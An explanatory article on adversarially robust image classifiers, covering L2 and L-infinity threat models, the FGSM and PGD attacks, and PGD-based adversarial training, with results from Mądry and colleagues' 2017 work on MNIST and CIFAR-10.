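# Adversarially robust image classifiers trained against L2 and L-infinity attacks

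## Small image changes that fool classifiers, and how their size is measured

An adversarially robust image classifier is a neural network that still labels an image correctly after someone has altered the image, within a stated limit, to cause an error. An ordinary classifier that labels 95 of every 100 photographs correctly can get all 100 wrong after changes that a person would hardly notice. The main remedy is adversarial training, which attacks the network at every training step and trains it to classify the attacked images correctly. L2 and L-infinity are two ways of measuring how much an image has changed, and a claim that a network is robust means little without specifying the measure and the size of change.

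### Images, scores and gradients

A computer represents a colour image as a list of numbers. Each pixel has three, for the amounts of red, green and blue, and an ordinary image file stores each as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide by 255, so the values run from 0 to 1. An image 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high becomes a vector x of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Altering the image means adding a second vector of the same length, δ, to get x + δ.

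A classifier turns x into one score per class and outputs the class with the highest score. The scores depend on the network's weights, the numbers (often millions of them) that training adjusts. Training uses a loss function to measure how wrong the network is, as a single number computed from the scores and the correct label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6.

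The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and training uses it to move the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The same calculation can hold the weights fixed and give the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This gradient has one entry per pixel value. The entry's sign shows which way to nudge that value to raise the loss, and its magnitude shows how much the nudge matters. An attacker who has this gradient can use it to change the image in a direction that raises the loss, making the network more wrong.

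### The discovery of adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For an image x and a chosen wrong label, they looked for the smallest change r that would make the network assign that label, while keeping every value of x + r between 0 and 1. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a neural network, so they used a general-purpose optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for the wrong label. This worked on every network and every image they tried. They published a set of randomly picked photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly before the change and "ostrich" after it. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 per pixel value, less than two of the 255 steps in an image file.

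In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues give equal credit to 2013 work by Biggio and colleagues, and trace research on evading machine-learning systems back to 2004.

Whether a change to an image fools a classifier depends far more on the change's direction than on its size. In experiments by Szegedy and colleagues on handwritten digits, accuracy was still 51% under random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable, but adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced it to zero.

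Each network's weak spots are partly accidental, but networks also share some of them. Adversarial examples built against a network with two hidden layers of 200 units also fooled a network with layers of 100 units on 20.3% of images, whereas random noise of greater average size fooled the smaller network on none. Examples built against the smaller network fooled the larger one on only 6.6%. Some examples also fooled networks trained on an entirely separate set of images.

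*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation of why small changes can fool a classifier. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values. If an attacker changes every value by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score grows by ε × m × n, where m is the average magnitude of a weight. The total can be large because all n changes raise the score. For example, if n = 3,072, m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the score rises by 0.96. If the directions were random, the changes would mostly cancel, and the score would typically move by around 0.02.

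Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. They tested this with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes a single step along the sign of the gradient and so would be optimal only if the loss were linear. Changing each pixel of a digit by 0.25 this way made one network misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The success of such a crude attack is good evidence for the linear account, at least for small changes. It does not explain why trained networks end up with such weights, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still starts from that question.

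### Threat models

An attacker who could change an image without limit could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and "dog" would then be the correct answer. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker may do. Carlini and colleagues divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

An attacker may aim for any wrong label or for one particular wrong label. A white-box attack uses the network's weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker can at most submit images and see the answers. Attackers who lack access to the weights commonly use a transfer attack, in which they compute adversarial examples on their own network and try them on the target. Most research on robust classifiers assumes the white-box case, following an old principle of cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its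 design secret. A network that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one with less.

The field has standardised the attacker's capability most. The attacker may add to an image x any change δ whose norm (a measure of a vector's length) is at most ε. An adversarial example is an x + δ within this limit that the classifier gets wrong. Papers differ on whether the classifier must have classified the original x correctly.

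A threat model applies to the people who test a defence as well as to those who propose it. If a defence is claimed to withstand L2 changes of up to 1.5, defeating it with a change measured in L-infinity reveals something useful about the network but does not refute the claim.

Carlini and colleagues argue that studying such attackers is useful beyond security because it can reveal rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a test on a million cases has less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but someone who deliberately searches for it may well find it.

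### The L2 and L-infinity norms

For a change δ with entries δ₁ to δₙ, the two norms are:

- L-infinity: ‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|), the largest change to any single pixel value.
- L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²), the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images.

The set of all changes within a limit is called a ball, although the L-infinity ball is shaped like a cube. An L-infinity limit lets the attacker change every value in the image, as long as no value changes by more than the limit. An L2 limit restricts the combined size of the changes, so the attacker can make small changes across the whole image or larger changes in a few places.

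Values of ε can be confusing because some papers give them on a scale from 0 to 255 and others on a scale from 0 to 1, so "8", "8/255" and "0.031" all denote the same L-infinity limit. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses both scales, with ε = 8 for small colour photographs and ε = 0.3 for handwritten digits. On a common scale, the limit for digits is almost ten times the limit for photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues report a result on colour photographs at ε = 0.1, but they rescaled the pixel values during preprocessing, so their 0.1 is not a tenth of the range from black to white. From here on, pixel values run from 0 to 1 unless otherwise stated.

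### Datasets and customary limits

Most of the results come from four collections of labelled images. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, so each image has 784 values. CIFAR-10, described in Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same format and number of images but 100 classes, so each class has only 500 training images. ImageNet has over 14 million photographs, and researchers normally use a 1,000-class subset. Networks usually receive these photographs at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values.

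Each dataset has customary limits. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the main public leaderboard for robust classifiers, adopted L-infinity 8/255 and L2 0.5 for both CIFAR datasets and L-infinity 4/255 for ImageNet. Work on ImageNet with the L2 norm commonly uses 3.0. For MNIST, the customary L-infinity limit is 0.3, which Mądry and colleagues used. The last column below gives √n × ε, the L2 size of a change that moves every value by the full L-infinity limit.

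| Dataset | Values per image (n) | L-infinity limit | L2 limit | L2 size of a full L-infinity change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | – | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 0.5 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 4/255 | 3.0 | 6.09 |

On CIFAR-10, the L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 and the L2 ball of radius 0.5 each include changes that the other excludes. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 size of 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit. To stay within that limit, an attacker could change only 254 of the 3,072 values by 8/255, or all of them by about 2.3/255. Changing a single value by 0.5, half its full range, just meets the L2 limit but is about sixteen times the L-infinity limit. A network could in principle withstand every change in one ball and fail on many in the other.

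The same holds on ImageNet, where the L2 limit of 3.0, spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values, allows each to change by about 2/255. *Adversarial Training for Free!*, by Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, gives the same equivalence. The limit also allows an attack to turn three pixels from pure black to pure white if it changes nothing else.

The limits are meant to be small enough that the correct label never changes. For MNIST, even a limit of 0.3 is arguably safe, because each pixel is nearly black or white and people can still read the digits when they are heavily distorted. But Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, so an earlier report of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 cannot have reflected real robustness.

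Norms are an imperfect measure of how noticeable an image change is to a person. For example, shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large L2 or L-infinity change that nobody would notice. Croce and colleagues therefore regard robustness to small changes in these norms as necessary but not sufficient.

### ResNet and WideResNet

Most of the robust classifiers in this literature are residual networks, or ResNets, which *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) introduced. They are convolutional, which means that each layer slides a set of small filters across the image and records where each filter's pattern occurs. The layers are grouped into blocks, each with a shortcut around it. If a block receives the input x and its layers compute F(x), the block outputs F(x) + x. The layers therefore only have to learn a correction to x, and the shortcut normally adds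 no weights.

Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Wide Residual Networks*, found that beyond a certain point, adding filters to each layer helps more than adding layers. The two numbers in a WideResNet's name give the number of convolutional layers and how many times wider they are than in the original design. WideResNet-70-16 has 70 convolutional layers, and its three groups of blocks have 256, 512 and 1,024 filters per layer, where the original had 16, 32 and 64. The number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width. For 40-layer networks, Zagoruyko and Komodakis list 0.6 million weights at a width factor of 1, 2.2 million at 2 and 35.7 million at 8. The larger versions take a lot of computation to train, but the two best entries on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 in 2021 were both WideResNet-70-16.

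### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is ideally the share that it classifies correctly under every change within the limit. Computing this exactly is intractable in general, and Croce and colleagues note that it is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. In practice, researchers run an attack on each test image and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might have fooled the network on more images.

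Networks with standard training have high clean accuracy but almost no robust accuracy. Shafahi and colleagues trained a WideResNet-32-10 on CIFAR-10 in the standard way. Its accuracy was 95.01% on clean images and 0.00% under projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small gradient steps.

Robust accuracy also depends heavily on what the attacker knows. Mądry and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with seven-step PGD attacks at 8/255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images and 50.0% when the attacker used the network's own gradients. When the attacker computed the changes on a separately trained copy and transferred them, accuracy was 64.2%. When that copy had received only standard training, accuracy was 86.0%, only 1.3 percentage points below the accuracy on clean images.

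## How projected gradient descent finds an adversarial image

The robust accuracies above come from projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that most work on robust classifiers uses for both testing and training. Given an image x with correct label y, and a network with weights θ, the attacker looks for the change δ that raises the loss L the most:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and every value of x + δ lying between 0 and 1.

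Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a large network, but if the score is linear, the solution can be derived in a few lines. PGD applies that solution repeatedly in small steps.

### The best change to a linear score

Suppose the score for the correct class is w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and the attacker wants to lower it. Adding δ to the image changes the score by w·δ, so the attacker looks for the δ that makes w·δ as negative as possible while staying within the limit. *Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks* (Chan, 2020) derives this δ for the L2 and L-infinity norms.

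Under an L-infinity limit, the attacker can choose each δᵢ between −ε and ε without regard to the others. The term wᵢδᵢ is lowest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the opposite sign to wᵢ, which makes the term −ε|wᵢ|. Adding up all n terms gives:

δ = −ε · sign(w), and w·δ = −ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = −ε‖w‖₁

Here ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values.

Under an L2 limit, all the entries draw on one shared budget. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·δ is never lower than −‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂, and so never lower than −ε‖w‖₂. The attacker reaches this bound by pointing δ directly away from w:

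δ = −ε · w / ‖w‖₂, and w·δ = −ε‖w‖₂

If w = (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, the best L-infinity change is (−0.1, 0.1), which changes the score by −0.3 − 0.4 = −0.7. This matches the formula, since the L1 norm of w is 7. The L2 norm of w is 5, so the best L2 change is (−0.06, 0.08), which changes the score by −0.18 − 0.32 = −0.5.

The number of pixel values affects L-infinity and L2 attacks differently. In the earlier example of 3,072 weights of magnitude 0.01, an L-infinity change of 8/255 moved the score by 0.96. The L2 norm of those weights is 0.55, so an attacker with the usual L2 limit of 0.5 can move the score by at most 0.28.

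### One step: the fast gradient sign method

A network's loss is nearly linear in the image over a short enough distance. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, then L(θ, x + δ, y) is approximately L(θ, x, y) + g·δ. The attacker wants to increase the loss, and the change of size at most ε that increases this approximation the most is ε · sign(g) under L-infinity and ε · g/‖g‖₂ under L2. The L-infinity version is FGSM, the one-step attack from the previous section, which needs only one gradient calculation per image.

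If the loss depends on the image only through a linear score, no attack within the same limit ε can raise the loss more than FGSM does. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this with logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on FGSM images with ε = 0.25.

For a neural network, the approximation gets worse as the attacker moves away from x. Mądry and colleagues tracked the loss of CIFAR-10 networks along straight lines from an image to its FGSM and PGD versions. Close to the image, the FGSM direction sometimes raised the loss faster, but by the edge of the ball PGD always reached a higher loss. A wide network with standard training kept 32.7% accuracy under FGSM at 8/255, but only 3.5% under 20 steps of PGD. Someone who tested only with FGSM would have concluded that an undefended network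 withstands attack on a third of images. The gap can be far larger for a network trained on FGSM images, so one-step attacks are risky for training.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The remedy is to take a short step, recompute the gradient at the new position and step again. *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, a 2016 paper by Kurakin and colleagues, introduced this as the "basic iterative method". In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) each step changes every pixel value by 1 on the 0–255 scale, and the number of steps is the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, so ε = 8 gives ten steps. Mądry and colleagues recognised the procedure as a form of projected gradient descent, a standard method for optimisation under constraints, and started it from a random point. (Descent refers to the negative of the loss. The loss itself goes up.)

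The attack runs as follows:

1. Draw a random change inside the ball and add it to x. This gives the starting image, z.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, at z.
3. Move z by a step of size α in the direction that would raise the loss most if the loss were linear.
4. If z has left the ball around the original image x, project it back.
5. Clip any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1, so that z is still a valid image.
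6. Repeat from the second step for a fixed number of steps, then check whether the network misclassifies z.

*Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), defines projection as moving to the nearest point in the ball. L-infinity projection clips each entry of the change to the range from −ε to ε. L2 projection scales down the whole change until its length is ε. If ε is 0.1 and a step produces the change (0.08, 0.15), projection onto the L-infinity ball gives (0.08, 0.10), because only the second entry was too large. The change has an L2 length of 0.17, so projection onto the L2 ball multiplies both entries by 0.1/0.17 and gives about (0.047, 0.088). L2 projection keeps the direction of the change, while L-infinity projection usually alters it.

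For L-infinity, a single clipping operation can do the work of both projection and the pixel limits:

z ← clip(z + α · sign(g)), where clip moves each value into the range from max(0, xᵢ − ε) to min(1, xᵢ + ε).

For example, if a pixel's original value is 0.02 and ε is 8/255, or about 0.031, the attack can change it to any value from 0 to 0.051.

The L2 rule takes two lines, where v is the total change from the original image:

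v = z + α · g/‖g‖₂ − x

z ← clip(x + v · min(1, ε/‖v‖₂)), where clip moves each value into the range from 0 to 1.

The final clipping keeps the image inside the L2 ball. The original values all lie between 0 and 1, so clipping can only bring an altered value closer to its original.

An L-infinity step moves every pixel value with a nonzero gradient by the same amount, however little that value affects the loss. An L2 step moves each value in proportion to its gradient, so it may leave most of the image almost unchanged. Dividing by the gradient's length, ‖g‖₂, gives every L2 step the same length. Otherwise, steps would be tiny wherever the gradient is small. Mądry and colleagues normalise the gradient because it makes the step size easier to choose. The code in *Input manipulation with pre-trained models*, a guide to the widely used robustness software library, takes L2 steps this way, adding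 10⁻¹⁰ to the gradient's length to prevent division by zero.

### Step size, number of steps and restarts

The step size and the number of steps must suit each other. If the steps are too short or too few, the attack stops before the loss levels off, but if they are too long, the linear approximation fails within a single step. An L-infinity step of 2ε or more sends every value with a nonzero gradient to one end of its allowed range, so the attack jumps between corners of the ball and never searches the interior.

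During training, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2/255 with ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and 40 steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3 for MNIST. In later tests, they used 100 steps of size 2.5ε/100, which add up to 2.5ε. Two points in an L2 ball are at most 2ε apart, and no pixel value in an L-infinity ball has to move more than 2ε, so the attack can reach the boundary from any starting point and still have some distance left to move along it.

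A run can end at a poor local maximum, where the loss is higher than at any nearby point but not the highest in the ball. Restarts reduce this risk. The tester runs PGD several times from different random points and counts the network as correct on an image only if it classifies the result of every run correctly. *Restarts and Ensembles*, a tutorial for the attack library secml-torch, implements this by keeping the strongest adversarial example for each image. Restarts help most on images where a single run rarely succeeds. If each run independently has a 10% chance of fooling the network on an image, 20 runs have an 88% chance of fooling it at least once.

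Mądry and colleagues measured both effects on their adversarially trained MNIST network, at an L-infinity limit of 0.3:

| Attack | Steps | Runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |
| PGD, targeted | 40 | 1 | 92.7% |
| PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss | 40 | 1 | 94.0% |

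The strongest attack uses 2,000 gradient calculations per image and makes the network misclassify 9.5% of the test images, on top of those it already gets wrong. FGSM uses one calculation and adds errors on 3.2%. On CIFAR-10, increasing the attack from seven steps to 20 lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%, and Mądry and colleagues found that other settings made little further difference.

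These differences are large enough to change the ranking of two defences, so a robust accuracy measured with PGD is incomplete without the number of steps, the step size and the number of runs. AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that is now the standard test, includes an improved PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

### Targeted attacks and the choice of loss

The attack described so far is untargeted, since it only raises the loss for the correct label. In a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for a chosen wrong label t and steps in the direction that lowers it, so the L-infinity step becomes z − α · sign(g). Projection and clipping stay the same.

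The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a version by Kurakin and colleagues that targets the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. This produces more striking mistakes but is harder than causing just any error. The survey also reports that images from iterative attacks stopped working once they were printed and photographed, whereas FGSM images often still worked.

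A targeted attack can be useful for measuring robustness because it pushes the image toward one wrong class from the start, while an untargeted attack may push it toward several. In the MNIST tests, the targeted version lowered accuracy to 92.7%, slightly below the 93.2% under untargeted PGD with the same number of steps. A thorough test can target every wrong class in turn, which takes nine attacks per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet.

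The attacker can also replace the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability of the correct class, whereas the classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability. Suppose there are three classes, and the network gives 0.40 to the correct class and 0.30 to each of the others. The loss is 0.92 and the answer is right. If the network instead gives 0.45 to the correct class, 0.50 to one wrong class and 0.05 to the other, the loss is only 0.80, but the answer is wrong. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would favour the first outcome, in which the attack fails.

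A margin loss avoids this mismatch. It is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class, so it is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the image. Its gradient is also the same however confident the network is, always 1 with respect to the highest wrong score and −1 with respect to the correct score. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the correct class's score is p − 1, where p is the probability of that class, so it shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1. Taking the gradient's sign or normalising it corrects for this, unless the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

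The best-known margin loss comes from an attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2016. As Chan presents it, the original attack has no fixed ε. It minimises

‖δ‖ + λ · max(gap, 0),

where gap is the amount by which the attacker's chosen class trails the highest-scoring other class, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Once the chosen class leads, the second term is zero and the optimiser only tries to make the change smaller. The attack thus looks for a small change that works, whereas PGD looks for the most harmful change of a given size.

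Mądry and colleagues took only the loss from the Carlini-Wagner attack and maximised it with PGD inside the usual ball. This loss was slightly weaker than cross-entropy against both of their adversarially trained networks. On MNIST, accuracy was 94.0% under the Carlini-Wagner loss and 93.2% under cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, it was 46.8% after 30 steps with the Carlini-Wagner loss and 45.8% after 20 steps with cross-entropy. The difference was much larger in transfer attacks on CIFAR-10, where images computed on a separately trained copy left accuracy at 78.7% with the Carlini-Wagner loss and 64.2% with cross-entropy. Two networks are too few to settle which loss is better in general, so a careful tester can run both and count only the images that the network classifies correctly under both.

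### The shape of the loss inside the ball

PGD moves uphill from wherever it starts, and a neural network's loss over the ball has many local maxima, so the result could depend heavily on the starting point. Earlier researchers had concluded that maximising the loss was hopeless and settled for one-step approximations. Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by restarting PGD a great many times.

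"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" first ran PGD from 20 random points around each of several images. In every run, the loss rose steadily and levelled off after a small number of steps. The paper then took five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and started PGD from 100,000 random points in the L-infinity ball around each, continuing every run until the loss stopped rising. It did this for both standard and adversarially trained networks. For each image and network, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no outliers. The whole range was much lower for the adversarially trained networks.

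The runs found many separate peaks in the loss, all of nearly equal height. Their end points lay about as far apart as random points in the ball. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, that is an L2 distance of about 1.4, while opposite corners of the ball are 3.5 apart. The angles between the changes to the image were close to 90 degrees, so the changes had almost nothing in common. Along the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point in the ball.

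Some of the changes PGD found had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image x. A linear approximation at x predicts that such changes lower the loss, but they raised it about as much as the other changes PGD found. FGSM cannot find these changes because it uses only the gradient at x.

### PGD as a "universal" first-order adversary

From these results Mądry and colleagues concluded that a network that withstands PGD should withstand every first-order attack, meaning any attack that uses only the values of the loss and its gradients. This conclusion shaped much of the later work. They reasoned that if 100,000 runs of PGD all end at about the same loss, other first-order attacks, which use the same information, will probably not do much better. Since nearly all optimisation in machine learning is first-order, robustness to these attacks would cover almost everything an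 attacker would try in practice. Defenders could then focus on training networks to withstand PGD instead of responding to each new attack.

Mądry and colleagues present the central step as a conjecture. They concede that a few isolated maxima with a much higher loss could exist, but argue that an attacker using first-order methods would be unlikely to find them either. The experiment limits how common such maxima can be. If 100,000 random starts lead to none, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 starts would. This is strong evidence that a random start is unlikely to reach one, but it covers only five images and the networks tested, and it doesn't apply to an attacker who searches in some other way.

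Mądry and colleagues compare their claim with cryptography, where security proofs assume an attacker with limited computing time. The comparison is imperfect because cryptographers allow the attacker any method within that time, whereas the first-order claim restricts the method. A white-box attacker has all the weights and can use them in ways other than gradient search, which gives only a lower bound on the highest loss. *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a chapter of an online tutorial, lists two alternatives. Exact combinatorial optimisation finds the true maximum, and convex relaxation gives a provable upper bound.

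Runs that end with similar losses can still have different outcomes. Robust accuracy depends on whether the final image crosses into another class, and for an image near the border, a small difference in loss can decide that. In the MNIST table above, going from one run to 20 lowers accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%, so for nearly 3% of the test images, the starting point determined whether the attack succeeded.

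Some outside evidence supported the claim for L-infinity attacks. Mądry and colleagues cite 2017 verification work in which Carlini and others found that adversarial training with PGD had increased robustness to any attack within the L-infinity limit, including attacks that do not use gradients. Mądry and colleagues also invited other researchers to attack their networks without access to the weights. The best of about fifteen attempts on the MNIST network reduced its accuracy to roughly 93%, and no attempt on the CIFAR-10 network reduced accuracy below the 64% reached by their own transfer attack. This test is weaker support because the attackers did not have access to the networks' gradients, which the claim is about.

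PGD failed most clearly on the same MNIST network under the L2 norm. In an early version of their paper, Mądry and colleagues reported that the network had good accuracy under L2 changes of up to 4.5, although it was trained only against L-infinity attacks. Changes that large can make people misread a digit, so the result should have raised doubts. Later work showed that PGD had greatly overestimated the network's robustness. In the final version, Mądry and colleagues added a decision-based attack, which uses only the network's predicted labels and no gradients, and it succeeded with much smaller changes than PGD needed.

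The probable cause is in the network's first layer. Training had left only three of its 32 filters active, and each compared individual pixels with a threshold. Below the threshold, a filter's output stays at zero under small changes, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. A larger change can still cross the threshold and alter the network's answer. This is a case of gradient masking, in which a network appears robust because its gradients mislead the attacker. The argument for PGD as a universal adversary does not cover attacks that work without gradients, so a tester who suspects masking has to try one.

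## Training a classifier on its own adversarial images

Adversarial training uses an attack such as PGD to generate adversarial images while the network is learning. The most effective images depend on the network's weights, so the trainer has to compute new ones each time the weights change.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss over the training images. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the limit:

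minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack from the previous section. The outer minimisation is training, which searches for weights that keep the loss low even after the most harmful change. Objectives of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

A low value of this objective would guarantee robustness. If the highest cross-entropy loss in the ball around an image is below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the network gives the correct class a probability above one half everywhere in the ball, so no allowed change can make the network misclassify the image. But PGD finds only a lower bound on the highest loss, and only for training images, so a low training loss is evidence of robustness but not proof.

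Both problems use cross-entropy as a proxy for whether the answer is wrong. As the previous section showed, an attack that maximises cross-entropy can select a change that leaves the answer right over one that makes it wrong. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) object to this in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* and propose giving the attacker and the trainer different objectives.

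### Danskin's theorem

To solve the outer problem, the trainer needs the gradient of the highest loss with respect to the weights. The difficulty is that the worst change, δ*, itself depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, from 1967, allows the trainer to ignore this dependence. Write φ(θ) for the highest loss around one image. Suppose that the set of allowed changes is closed and bounded, that the loss is differentiable in θ for every δ, and that its gradient is continuous in both θ and δ. If exactly one change δ* reaches the maximum, then

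∇φ(θ) = ∇θ L(θ, x + δ*, y), treating δ* as a constant.

For a linear score w·x, the training gradient is correct even if the attack is treated as a constant. Under an L-infinity limit of ε, the attacker can lower the score to w·x − ε‖w‖₁. If no weight is zero, the gradient of this worst score with respect to w is x − ε·sign(w). Differentiating w·(x + δ*) with the perturbation δ* = −ε·sign(w) held constant gives the same result, although δ* changes whenever a weight changes sign.

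The trainer can therefore run the attack, treat the attacked image as an ordinary training image, and compute the usual gradient. But real networks violate the theorem's conditions in several ways.

Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so the loss has kinks where it is not differentiable. Mądry and colleagues argue that this problem hardly matters because the kinks take up no volume and training practically never lands on one.

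PGD also finds local maxima, and nobody can check whether they are the highest. Mądry and colleagues argue that the theorem still applies to a smaller region in which the local maximum is the highest point. A training step then lowers the loss at the adversarial example PGD found, though perhaps not at the worst one. This works only if the attack is reasonably good. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a toy problem in which the attacker must maximise max(x′, 0)² for x′ between −1 and 1. The maximum is at x′ = 1, but the function is flat for negative x′, so a gradient attack that starts at a negative value never moves. Training on such a point gives a weight gradient of zero, so learning stops.

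The most serious problem arises when several changes to an image produce the same highest loss. Mądry and colleagues stated, as a corollary of the theorem, that a step against the gradient at any one of these changes lowers the highest loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues disproved this with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023). *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes their result and explains that the right direction depends on all of these changes.

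Suppose that two changes to an image give the same highest loss, and that the gradients of the loss with respect to two weights are (2, 1) for one change and (−1, 1) for the other. A small step against (2, 1) lowers the loss for the first change but raises it for the second, so the highest loss goes up. A small step in the direction (0, −1) lowers both. This case is plausible because PGD finds many separate local maxima with nearly equal loss around a single image.

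Latorre and colleagues proposed a method that accounts for several maximisers at once. Compared with PGD on CIFAR-10, the method increased robustness faster early in training and made training more stable. But PGD gave better results on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation (a common rescaling of the values inside a network), and Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain why.

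In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) studied a game in which the attacker and the trainer take turns, each making the best possible move against the other's last one. Even with a linear classifier, the game may never settle, although it has a unique equilibrium that is provably robust. Ordinary adversarial training changes the weights only slightly at each turn, so the proof does not directly apply to it.

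The case for using the gradient at the attacked image is therefore mostly empirical. In the experiments by Mądry and colleagues, the loss on adversarial images fell steadily throughout training. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) likewise states that the theorem does not strictly apply, but that the method gives good robustness in practice, at least against the type of change used in training.

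### The training loop

The 2017 recipe for CIFAR-10 runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels, and apply random crops and flips, as in ordinary training.
2. Move each image to a random point in the L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 around it.
3. Keep the weights fixed and take seven PGD steps of size 2/255, projecting back into the ball after each.
4. Compute the cross-entropy loss on the attacked images, using the original labels.
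5. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights, treating the attacked images as constants, and update the weights once.
6. Repeat with the next batch.

The network trains only on attacked images. Training for L2 robustness uses the L2 versions of the attack's step and projection but is otherwise the same.

Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting PGD within a batch, because each image gets a new random start on every pass through the training set. Most of the method's extra computation comes from calculating eight gradients per batch, where ordinary training calculates one.

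### The 2017 results and the effect of network size

Mądry and colleagues trained two residual networks on CIFAR-10, a simple one and a version ten times as wide. The table gives their accuracy at 8/255:

| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Standard | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Simple | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
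| Wide | Standard | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

PGD training raised the wide network's accuracy under the 20-step attack from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered its clean accuracy by 7.9 points. Mądry and colleagues called the robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory", and later attacks reduced the 45.8% figure somewhat.

Results were much better on MNIST. The adversarially trained network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack in the previous section's table, whereas the same network with standard training fell from 99.2% on clean images to 6.4% under FGSM.

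Both adversarially trained networks were at least as accurate against attacks with smaller perturbation limits as they were at the limit used in training. Above that limit, the MNIST network's accuracy soon dropped sharply.

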